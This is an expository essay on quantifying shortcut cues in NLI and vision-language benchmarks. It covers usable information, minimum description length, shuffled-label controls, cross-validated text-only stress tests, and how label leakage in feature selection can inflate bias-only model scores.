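Almost every SNLI hypothesis contains a weak cue, and about a third contain a strong one. Some patterns probably passed the lowest threshold by chance, because a pattern needed to occur in only 50 hypotheses to count.

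### Usable information

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. A bias score should use the probabilities themselves, so that it can distinguish the perfect cue from the weak one, and its definition should state which models it applies to. Usable information meets both requirements.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a problem with Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else the encrypted message is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that an observer is able to use:

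$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f(y \mid \varnothing)}\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model $f$ gives to the correct label. The formula takes the lowest average loss that a model in the family can reach with an empty input, $\varnothing$, and subtracts the lowest it can reach with the real input. The difference is the usable information, in bits. The usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if the family contains every possible function. It is zero if the input and the label are independent, whatever the label distribution, so the majority baseline needs no separate correction.

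To score a shortcut, one puts $b(x)$ in place of $x$. For three datasets on which a bias-only model would score 54%, a model that knows the true probabilities gets very different amounts of information:

| Share of examples with the cue | How often the cue is right | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 100% | 54% | 0.49 bits |
| 62% | 67% | 54% | 0.21 bits |
| 100% | 54% | 54% | 0.13 bits |

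Usable information alone doesn't determine a cue's strength and prevalence either, because a perfect cue in 8% of the examples would also provide 0.13 bits. But a model using that cue would be only 39% accurate, so reporting both accuracy and usable information narrows the possibilities.

In practice, one trains a model twice, once with the input and once with an empty string, and compares the losses on new examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for SNLI with BERT. They report the results by label, and averaging over the three nearly balanced labels gives:

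| Input | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 bits |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.11 bits |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 bits |
| Words that occur in both sentences, the rest masked | 0.30 bits |
| Premise only | 0.00 bits |

An input can provide at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The hypothesis alone provides 36% of that maximum and 48% of what BERT gets from both sentences. The 0.30 bits for overlapping words may overstate the shortcut, because the masks still reveal each sentence's length, which is itself a cue in SNLI.

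*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns such measurements into pass-or-fail tests, treating a feature as useless if it provides less than 0.01 bits. Word overlap in SNLI clearly fails this test, providing 0.289 of the 0.969 bits that the language model T5 gets from the complete pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable with BERT's because T5 generates its answer as text, and the loss is averaged over the tokens of that text.

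They also tested datasets of human preferences, which developers use to train language models to give better answers. In one dataset built from Reddit comments, the difference in length between two responses provided 0.066 bits about which one people preferred, compared with 0.117 bits from the responses themselves. Their other tests imply that T5 gets about 0.135 bits from the two together. The length difference can be calculated from the responses, so T5 evidently doesn't extract all the length information when it receives only the text. Because computing a feature can make information usable, a well-chosen feature can even score higher than the complete example.

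A bias with a low score in bits can also have a large effect on training. When the researchers removed pairs in which one response was at least twice as long as the other, a model trained on the rest wrote responses averaging 57 words, down from 109.

Bits permit many comparisons, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the framework to other questions, describes this common scale as the framework's key strength. But the maximum number of bits still varies between datasets. A dataset with two balanced labels can provide at most 1 bit, so 0.5 bits is half of the possible information there but less than a third in SNLI.

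Usable information is also more sensitive to overconfidence than accuracy is. For example, a model might be right on 70% of examples with three balanced labels but always give its answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss would be 2.30 bits, more than the 1.58 bits of pure guessing, so the estimate would be −0.72 bits. True usable information can't be negative, because the definition lets the observer ignore the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on SNLI. After ten epochs, the estimates had dropped to their lowest point while accuracy had declined only slightly. It is therefore important to stop training before the model becomes overconfident, or to calibrate it.

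Shallow models pose a bigger problem because the definition uses the best model in the family, and a BERT model trained on 2,000 examples belongs to the same family as one trained on all of MNLI. Usable information can therefore reflect a weakness that comes from having few parameters, but not one that comes from little training. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that it depends on the data's representation and on how expressive the model is. For SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues checked that they had enough training data by showing that 80% of it gave the same estimate as all of it, a check that a shallow model is supposed to fail.

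### Description length

Description length takes the amount of training data into account. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Alice sends the first block of $n_1$ labels without any model, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ labels. Both then train the same model on this block. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, and a label costs few bits if the model gave it a high probability. They train again on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the dataset. With $S$ blocks, the total is

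$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\, \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $B_s$ is block number $s$ and $q_s$ is the model trained on all the blocks before it. This is the area under the curve that shows how the loss falls as the training data grow.

Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 examples and three labels, and a bias-only model eventually reaches a loss of 1 bit per label on both. On the first dataset, it reaches that loss after 100 examples, and the total is $158 + 900$, or about 1,060 bits. On the second, the loss stays at 1.5 bits until the model has 500 examples, and the total is $158 + 600 + 500$, or about 1,260 bits. The shortcut in the first dataset is easier to learn, even though the final accuracies could be identical.

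Voita and Titov tested the measure on classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a classifier can learn only by memorizing the vocabulary. With ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The description length was correctly longer for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). Across ten classifier settings for this layer, accuracy was misleading in eight and description length in none.

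They point out that earlier researchers got sensible comparisons only by shrinking the classifier or its training set. They see these restrictions as indirect ways of measuring how much effort the classifier needs. The same reasoning applies to shallow models and weak learners. Description length uses the whole learning curve, while a shallow model's accuracy corresponds to one point on it.

*Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) applied the method to whole datasets and tested whether answers to simpler subquestions help a question-answering system. These answers helped most at intermediate stages of learning and helped less as the training data grew, which partly explains why earlier studies that considered only final performance had found little benefit. A shortcut could be overlooked in the same way if a full-input model eventually learns to do without it.

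Ethayarajh and colleagues object that description length depends on the order of the examples, so it is unsuitable for measuring a dataset's difficulty. Perez and colleagues deal with this by averaging over five random orders and reporting the standard error, which seems sufficient. But description length also depends on the model, the training procedure and the number of examples. It is useful for comparing inputs or datasets under identical conditions but means little on its own.

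Description length is easier to read as a compression ratio, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model divided by the description length. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) report this ratio next to accuracy. They trained simple classifiers to tell from BERT's internal states whether all the words of an MNLI hypothesis occur in its premise. Accuracy was 88.8% for ordinary BERT and 93.0% for one debiased version, while compression rose from 3.2 to 4.9. They balanced their data so that half the pairs had full overlap, so the score measures how easily a classifier can detect overlap, regardless of how common overlap is in MNLI.

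### Shuffled labels and sampling error

All these scores need a comparison with chance. One control is to shuffle the labels, train the same model in the same way and test it on new examples with shuffled labels. The inputs now carry no information about the labels, so accuracy should not exceed the majority baseline by more than sampling error. If it does, the procedure has a mistake, such as testing on examples the model has already seen. The shuffling has to come before any step that uses labels, including the choice of features, because otherwise the control can't detect a leak in that step. A separate control with randomly chosen words is still needed to test whether the choice of words matters.

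One shuffle isn't enough on a small dataset. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests what language models know about geography, repeats the shuffling ten times and averages the results. For some of its tasks, it then calculates

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}.$$

If the error with shuffled labels equals the majority baseline's error, this score equals the share of the possible gain and is again 28% for MNLI.

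Shuffled labels differ from the "control tasks" in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task, such as the one in the paper's part-of-speech experiment, gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a classifier can memorize the labels and score well on new sentences. The control therefore measures the classifier's capacity to memorize, whereas fully shuffled labels leave nothing to learn that would help with new examples.

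Researchers can also control for a known cue by shuffling labels only among examples that share it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses classifiers on a language model's internal states, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a classifier can still use position but nothing else. For NLI, one could shuffle labels among hypotheses of the same length. The difference between the real accuracy and the control's accuracy would then measure the signal beyond length.

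Even without any mistakes, accuracy on a finite test set is uncertain. Its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

for $n$ independent test examples. At an accuracy of 54%, this is 0.5 points with 10,000 examples and 3.3 points with 230, the approximate size of the test sets that Vania and colleagues used. A 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction. Dividing by the possible gain widens it further, so with 10,000 examples MNLI's 28% is uncertain by about 1.5 points.

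The formula doesn't cover differences between training runs, which can be larger, and it understates the uncertainty if the examples are related. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the complexity of the model family. Simple models therefore have a statistical advantage whether or not they learn shortcuts first.

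### Training on the test set

The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues combines several of these ideas but uses a model that isn't weak. It checks benchmarks that are supposed to require looking at pictures or videos. Most of these consist only of a test set, so they have no training data for a bias-only model.

Brown and colleagues solve this with cross-validation. They randomly divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions, answer options and correct answers from four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been in the test part once. For the text-only model, they fine-tune Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, for one epoch with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to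 the correct option. On questions with numerical answers, the model gets partial credit for close answers.

A language model knows a lot before this training. It can estimate a refrigerator's height without seeing the refrigerator. Brown and colleagues therefore also test the model without any training on the benchmark and subtract that score:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
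|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (knowledge-heavy questions from many disciplines) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar (control) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

The gains were calculated before rounding. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and some of the regularities are obvious. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions about whether books or another object is closer, the answer is books. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench are all about 90 centimeters in their longest dimension, so a model that has learned this doesn't need the video to estimate their size.

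MMStar serves as a control because its questions were selected to require the picture. Before training, Qwen scores about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. An ordinary test without pictures, which omits this training, would not have shown the difference.

A model may be able to answer many of a benchmark's questions without the pictures even when the gain is small. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without them, presumably from general knowledge. Subtracting the earlier score removes this kind of success from the gain. The gain is therefore the better measure of patterns in the benchmark itself, but the score after training shows how much of the benchmark a model can solve without pictures.

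The gains are also less exact than they look. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, MMMU's gain changed from −0.7 to +5.4. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, partly because training taught the model the answer format. Gains on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, while those on VSI-Bench varied much less.

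Some of the difference between the benchmarks may also come from their size, since each round leaves about 4,100 training questions for VSI-Bench and fewer than 700 for MMMU. Size may likewise explain why Poliak and colleagues found no gain on the small NLI datasets. Brown and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds and warn that a stronger model might find more shortcuts.

Splitting the questions at random can also inflate the score if several are about the same scene, since the answers to some may help predict others. Keeping each scene's questions together reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the signal is not specific to individual scenes.

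To check whether such signals identify the right questions, Brown and colleagues removed questions and compared the results with random removal. With hand-written filters based on answer statistics, they removed 54% of VSI-Bench. They then tested a video model that they had trained on 10,000 similar questions:

| Questions kept | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
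| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| After random removal of 54% | – | – | 12.4 on average |

A wider difference means the remaining questions depend more on the video. An automatic procedure that repeatedly removes the questions with the highest bias scores widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 at the same removal rate. On MMMU, removing 100 questions changed another model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range produced by 1,000 random removals.

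The comparison with random removal makes this much better evidence than the drop in the score without video, which was bound to happen once the easily guessed questions were gone. But the result depends on the model being tested. Only two of the seven models showed an increase of more than 2.2 points after filtering, and they were the two that had scored highest without video. The choice of bias-only model matters too. Brown and colleagues also built a random forest, a much simpler classifier, with hand-made features. The questions they removed using Qwen and those they removed using the forest had only 68 in common, out of 1,132 in total.

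The method audits test sets, so a high score doesn't necessarily apply to training data. For VSI-Bench, there is separate evidence that it does. Brown and colleagues generated the 10,000 similar questions from other scenes, using the benchmark's templates. Training the video model on them raised its score without video by 18.8 points, close to the 17.9 points Qwen gained from the test questions. These regularities evidently come from how the questions are made and aren't peculiar to the test set.

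Qwen2-7B has about 30,000 times as many parameters as DBR's classifier, but its results are easier to interpret because a text-only model cannot see the video, however capable it is. When the input excludes something essential to the task, a stronger model gives a tighter lower bound on the accuracy achievable without it. A bias-only model has to be weak when it receives everything it needs to do the task properly, as shallow models do in NLI.

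Hypothesis-only models fall in between. Even a very capable model can't compare a hypothesis with a premise it hasn't seen, but it may use general knowledge to predict that "A group of people are sleeping on Pluto" is unlikely to follow from the description of a photo. Testing the model before and after training, as Brown and colleagues do, would help separate such knowledge from the hypothesis writers' habits.

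## When the correct label leaks into the features

DBR's small classifier scored 97.25% on MNLI using three words per example, while BERT scored 84.5% using both complete sentences. If the 97.25% measured shortcuts, MNLI's bias score would be 96%, compared with 28% using the hypotheses alone.

Label leakage could explain such a gap. It happens when researchers choose or encode a bias-only model's features in a way that reveals the correct label.

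### Choosing features with the label in hand

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and each example contains two cues. Each cue points to the correct label 70% of the time, independently of the other. A model that receives both cues is also right 70% of the time, because it follows the cues when they agree, which makes it right in 84% of those cases, and has to guess when they disagree.

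Suppose someone who knows the correct label gives the model only one of the two cues, choosing one that points to that label whenever possible. Both cues are wrong in 9% of the examples, so a model that follows the cue it gets is right 91% of the time.

| What the model receives | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 70% | 0.78 bits |
| One cue, chosen at random | 70% | 0.88 bits |
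| One cue that supports the likelier label | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| One cue that supports the correct label, if there is one | 91% | 0.62 bits |

The losses are calculated on the assumption that the model assigns 70% probability to the label any single cue suggests, regardless of who picked the cue. With three cues per example, accuracy is 78% from the complete input and 97% from a cue picked using the correct label. The match with DBR's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that three cues per example are enough to produce a leak of this size.

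Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved two lemmas about this. Let $F$ be the true distribution of the data and $x_S$ the features that a selection method keeps. If the method uses the label, there are cases in which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{S(x,y)})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big],$$

so part of the input predicts the label better than all of it. If the method uses only the input, this can never happen:

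$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{S(x)})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

The proof of the inequality for label-blind methods uses the fact that processing an input can't add information about the label. Processing also can't raise the best possible accuracy, since anyone who has the whole example can make the same selection and ignore the rest.

The limit holds on average but can fail for individual examples. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". If the selection leaves out "denies", a readmission risk of 55% might look like 80%.

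For a classifier like DBR's, the problem can be worse than the lemma suggests. $F(y \mid x_S)$ depends only on the selected values, but a classifier trained on selected words can also learn from how they were selected. Suppose each example has ten words, each "red" or "blue" at random, and a coin toss decides its label. No model should beat 50%. But if the selector shows "red" for one label and "blue" for the other whenever it can, a classifier trained on these selections will be right 99.9% of the time, so a dataset without any shortcuts would get an almost perfect bias score.

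Jethani and colleagues also tested for leakage on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. They tried seven common methods that use the label, including integrated gradients, which DBR uses. On all three datasets, many of these methods picked features that predicted the label better than the complete input did.

Selected features can beat the complete input even without leakage, because real models are imperfect and sometimes predict better from fewer features. In a synthetic test in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), a predictor trained on all eleven features scored 0.578, while one trained on only the two that mattered scored 0.700. Guessing would score 0.5. Jethani and colleagues gauged this effect with two methods that ignore the label, so any advantage those methods had over the complete input must have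 come from imperfect models. That advantage was smaller than the one for label-based methods, so leakage was probably the main cause of the label-based methods' advantage.

### Three explanations for the 97.25%

DBR's accuracy could come from real shortcuts, from the choice of words, from the vectors that represent them, or from a mixture.

Some of the selected words, such as "not" and "never", are real shortcuts, but they can't easily account for 97%. If three words predicted the label that reliably in new examples, BERT should have scored far above 84.5%, because its predictions depended most on these words.

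Also, BERT's accuracy was measured on examples it had never seen, while the small classifier's was measured on examples the identification model had already trained on. The fairer comparison is with the identification model's accuracy on its own training examples. Li and colleagues don't report it, but it is probably close to 100% after 12 epochs. Compared with that, 97.25% is much less surprising and much weaker evidence about MNLI.

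The choice of words could leak the label because Li and colleagues computed the attributions for the correct label, not the one BERT predicted. In their illustration, which uses a pair about flying low, BERT predicted the wrong label, but the attributions are for the correct one.

DBR ignores the sign of the attributions, which makes this leak considerably weaker than it could be. In the example with two cues, the leak depended on skipping cues that pointed away from the correct label, and DBR can select those cues just as easily.

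With two labels, the correct label does not affect the ranking. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and its attributions to the two labels differ only in sign. QQP has two labels, so the missing three-word accuracy for QQP would have been a useful comparison.

With three labels, a word's attributions still add up to zero, but their sizes can differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each word has one attribution per label instead of 768:

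| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

A ranks above B when the correct label is entailment and below B when it is contradiction. The choice of words can therefore still reveal something about the label in MNLI and FEVER, though probably less than a signed ranking would.

Words selected without regard to the sign of their attributions can still be informative. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) showed that features with large negative attributions often carry a lot of information about the correct class. One reason is the softmax. If a word raises the score for contradiction by 0.5 and the other two scores by 1, the probability of contradiction falls from 33% to 23%. In an image experiment, they removed the 90% of features with the largest attributions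 of either sign, and the retrained model did 6% worse than after random removal. Removing features by signed value instead left the negative ones in place, and the retrained model did better. By this reasoning, DBR's ranking should find words that matter for the decision whatever the label is, and accuracy that comes from such words isn't leakage.

That leaves the word vectors, whose encoder Li and colleagues don't specify. If it was the identification model, encoding each word in the context of its sentence pair, the vectors would contain some information about that model's prediction for the whole pair. On the model's own training examples, that prediction is nearly always the correct label, so the vectors for almost any three words would leak the label.

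The training settings fit this explanation. Li and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning BERT. If they also used it for the small classifier, 112 updates could not have moved the network far from its random starting weights. To reach 97% so quickly, the classifier would have needed inputs that already separated the labels almost perfectly. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on those labels would do that, but vectors of isolated words from BERT as downloaded almost certainly would not.

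This makes the vectors the most likely main source of the 97.25%, but the evidence is circumstantial. The published description fits all three explanations, and Li and colleagues ran no test to distinguish them. If their encoder was plain BERT, the most likely main source would instead be the choice of words.

### Selections that encode a prediction

Selecting words without using the correct label removes label leakage as the lemmas define it, but the choice of words can still convey much more information than the words themselves contain.

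*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case with pictures of handwritten digits. A selector network receives the whole picture and passes a single pixel to a predictor network, which then names the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like. But the two networks trained together and learned to use the pixel's position as a code for the digit, so the predictor only has to decode the selector's classification.

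Oosterhuis and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the label is the sum of two random bits:

| First bit | Second bit | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First bit: 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second bit: 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second bit: 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The predictor receives at most one bit but can always compute the sum. The selector makes this possible using only the bits it leaves out, without access to the label.

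Codes can also arise without joint training. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, consider three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with 90% reliability if $c$ is 1, and copies $b$ with 90% reliability if $c$ is 0. If a selector shows a predictor only the relevant bit, the predictor can reach 90% accuracy. But $a$ on its own matches the label only 70% of the time, because it is irrelevant in half of the examples. The other 20 points come from knowing which bit was selected, which reveals $c$. Puli and colleagues therefore say that a selection encodes if knowing which features were selected helps predict the label beyond what their values provide.

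Llama 3, a language model, showed the same behavior. It was given short reviews with one adjective describing the writer's day and another describing a movie, and some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the two. Llama was asked for the sentiment about the movie and all the words behind its answer. In more than 70% of cases, it picked the adjective that really applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

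A well-trained BERT could predict the label by proper reasoning over both sentences, then encode its prediction in the three words it chooses. A bias-only classifier given those words could then approach BERT's own 84.5% accuracy without any label leakage, even if the words themselves were far less predictive.

Ruling this out completely is hard. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selection leaks nothing about the label or the unselected features only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. Picking the three highest-ranked words breaks this condition, because a word's rank depends on the other words. They tested four existing selection methods on a toy problem with ten binary features, for which they could calculate the best performance possible without leakage. All four methods exceeded it, including one that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had designed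 to prevent such codes.

A partial remedy is to keep the predictor from learning the code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly chosen features, so that the choice of features tells it nothing about the label during training. For DBR, this would mean training the small classifier on three random words per example and then testing it on the three selected words. On the red-and-blue dataset, its accuracy would stay at 50%. EVAL-X would not help with the two cues, where accuracy would still be 91% because the selected cue does point to the correct label. It is therefore useful only when the selection was made without the label.

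### Checks that would settle the question

Four changes to DBR's procedure would distinguish the explanations. The table lists how each change should affect the accuracy if one explanation accounted for nearly all of it. If several explanations contributed, the drops would be smaller.

| Change | Real shortcuts | Choice of words leaks | Word vectors leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random words per example | Falls | Falls | Stays high |
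| Vectors of isolated words from BERT as downloaded | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Words picked and encoded by a BERT trained on other examples | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| The same, with attributions to the predicted label | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

Random words are the cheapest check. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) defines the leak in a mask $M$, the pattern of kept and removed features, as its mutual information with the class $C$:

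$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

If the mask depends on neither the class nor the content, it leaks no information about the label. Any accuracy with random words must then come from the words or their vectors, and three random words from a sentence pair seldom include a good shortcut.

Researchers need to test the random-words classifier on examples it hasn't trained on. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a classifier on a randomly selected tenth of each beer review, and it labeled about 95% of its training examples correctly. A model trained on complete reviews labeled only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that selection can create links between meaningless patterns and labels even in a clean dataset. The red and blue words show that this can happen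 in principle, but this classifier did poorly on validation data, so it may have just memorized its training examples.

Using a BERT trained on other examples requires cross-validation, which Brown and colleagues used for their text-only model. Here, each part of the training set would get its words and vectors from an identification model trained on the other parts. The vectors could then reveal only that model's predicted label, which is correct about 84% of the time on MNLI.

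Without this step, attributing the predicted label instead of the correct one makes little difference. BERT predicts the correct label on examples it has memorized, so a selection that appears to ignore the correct label still uses it. The lemma for label-blind methods doesn't apply to these examples because BERT was trained on their labels.

Using the development set would avoid all this work, because the identification model never trained on it. Li and colleagues could have picked words there by predicted label and compared the small classifier's accuracy with BERT's 84.5%. A result well above 84.5% would be surprising and need another explanation. A result just below it would still be ambiguous, since the selection might encode BERT's prediction. Using plain vectors of isolated words and a judge trained on random words would help resolve this ambiguity. Cross-validation is worth the extra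 effort when the aim is to score the training examples, as it is in DBR.

### Finding leaks with a weak model

Researchers who evaluate written explanations face a similar problem. They often score a rationale, a text that justifies an answer, by how much it helps a model predict that answer. A rationale that only states the answer, such as "The answer is True", therefore scores very well without justifying it.

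Some leaks are easy to find with a keyword search. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) searched 10,000 rationales written by a language model for phrases such as "supports the given label", which show that the model had the answer in advance. The search found about 50 such rationales, which people then rewrote. But it would miss a rationale constructed to fit the label without mentioning it.

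Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a more general detector for *RORA*, their method of scoring rationales. They train fastText, the simple classifier that others had used on hypotheses, to predict the answer from the rationale alone. They then use integrated gradients to measure how much the classifier relies on each word, average each word's attributions over the dataset, and treat words whose average exceeds a threshold as leaks. A language model rewrites these words to fit each possible answer. They train the evaluation model on all the versions and penalize it for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is the amount of usable information that the rationale adds to the question.

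The method was tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps. REV, in the last column, is an earlier scoring method.

| Rationale | RORA | RORA without leak correction | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 |
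| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 |

Only the full method ranks both sets of facts highest and gives them nearly the same score. Without the correction, stating the answer scores more than five times as high as the facts. RORA's scores also correlated better with human ratings of individual rationales, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV, though 0.36 is still modest. The scores depend on the settings, and all of them shrink towards zero when the penalty is very large.

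Jiang and colleagues wanted the detector to be small, briefly trained and insensitive to context, for the same reason that others keep bias-only models weak. The usual limitation applies too, since a good reason will also look like a leak if it is easy to recognize. DBR reverses the roles, with a large, fully trained model selecting the words and a weak model taking them as input.

RORA's way of finding words could be adapted to measure a dataset. A small model would produce one list of suspicious words from part of the data, and the bias-only model would see only the listed words in the remaining examples. An example's own label could then not influence which of its words the bias-only model sees. This list would closely resemble the word lists that Liu, Zheng and colleagues made for *HypoNLI*, with which a classifier reached 49.8% accuracy on MNLI. A model given three words chosen without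 leakage may well score closer to 49.8% than to 97%.

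## What a low score can miss

When a bias-only model does no better than the majority baseline, it is tempting to conclude that the dataset is clean. Written out, the argument is:

1. If the dataset contained shortcuts, the bias-only model would beat the majority baseline.
2. The bias-only model does not beat the majority baseline.
3. Therefore, the dataset contains no shortcuts.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when the bias-only model scores low. A shortcut raises the score only if it lies in the part of the example that the model sees, the model can learn it from its training, and learning it changes enough answers to measurably affect accuracy.

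*MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalized vision-language models, blacked out the pictures and tested six existing models on the text alone. They scored close to what a model should get without useful information, and the paper takes this as proof of "the effectiveness and robustness of our query design". But the test involved no training on the benchmark, so it could have missed shortcuts that models learn through such training. Brown and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions only by training a model on that benchmark.

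### Shortcuts that need both halves

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two altered versions of SNLI to show how badly premise 1 can fail.

One version of the dataset contains three copies of every example, each with a different label and with the name of that label as its premise. For example, "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model gives all three copies the same answer, so it is right on one of them and scores exactly one third. A full-input model can get the label from the premise and score 100%.

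A premise-only model would expose this trick immediately. For the other version, Feng and colleagues therefore split the label between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
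| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, knowing only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains B, leaves all three labels equally likely. Either half alone provides 0 bits of information about the label, while both together provide all 1.58 bits.

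When a dataset contains only these nine combinations, hypothesis-only and premise-only models both score one third. If the original sentences are kept, a hypothesis-only model can still score about 70% by using SNLI's ordinary shortcuts, but that score does not show that a perfect shortcut is also present.

In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call evidence "synergistic" if only the combined input carries it. They use the word as praise, because answering a good question about a picture should require both the question and the picture. Labeling a good NLI pair should likewise require both sentences. But the code words also provide evidence only when both sentences are present, so comparing partial inputs cannot distinguish them from a well-made example.

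Nobody writes code words into real datasets, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural shortcut of this kind. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise:

| Input | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.10% |
| Hypothesis and the premise's last noun | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.28% |

The "hard" examples are the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Adding the noun raises accuracy by 4.5 points, and $4.5/29.9$ is 15%, the share of hard examples that Feng and colleagues report as solved. This is a net figure, so if the noun also made the model fail on some easy examples, it solved more than 15% of the hard ones. The noun also closes a quarter of the gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input models.

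In one of the newly solved examples, a boy smiles at the camera in the premise and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The noun, "camera", doesn't contradict crying, but in several of SNLI's training examples a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. In the other published example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. This noun is weak but reasonable evidence. Feng and colleagues treat the whole 4.5-point gain as a shortcut because the noun looks useless to people, but some of it may come from sensible guesses.

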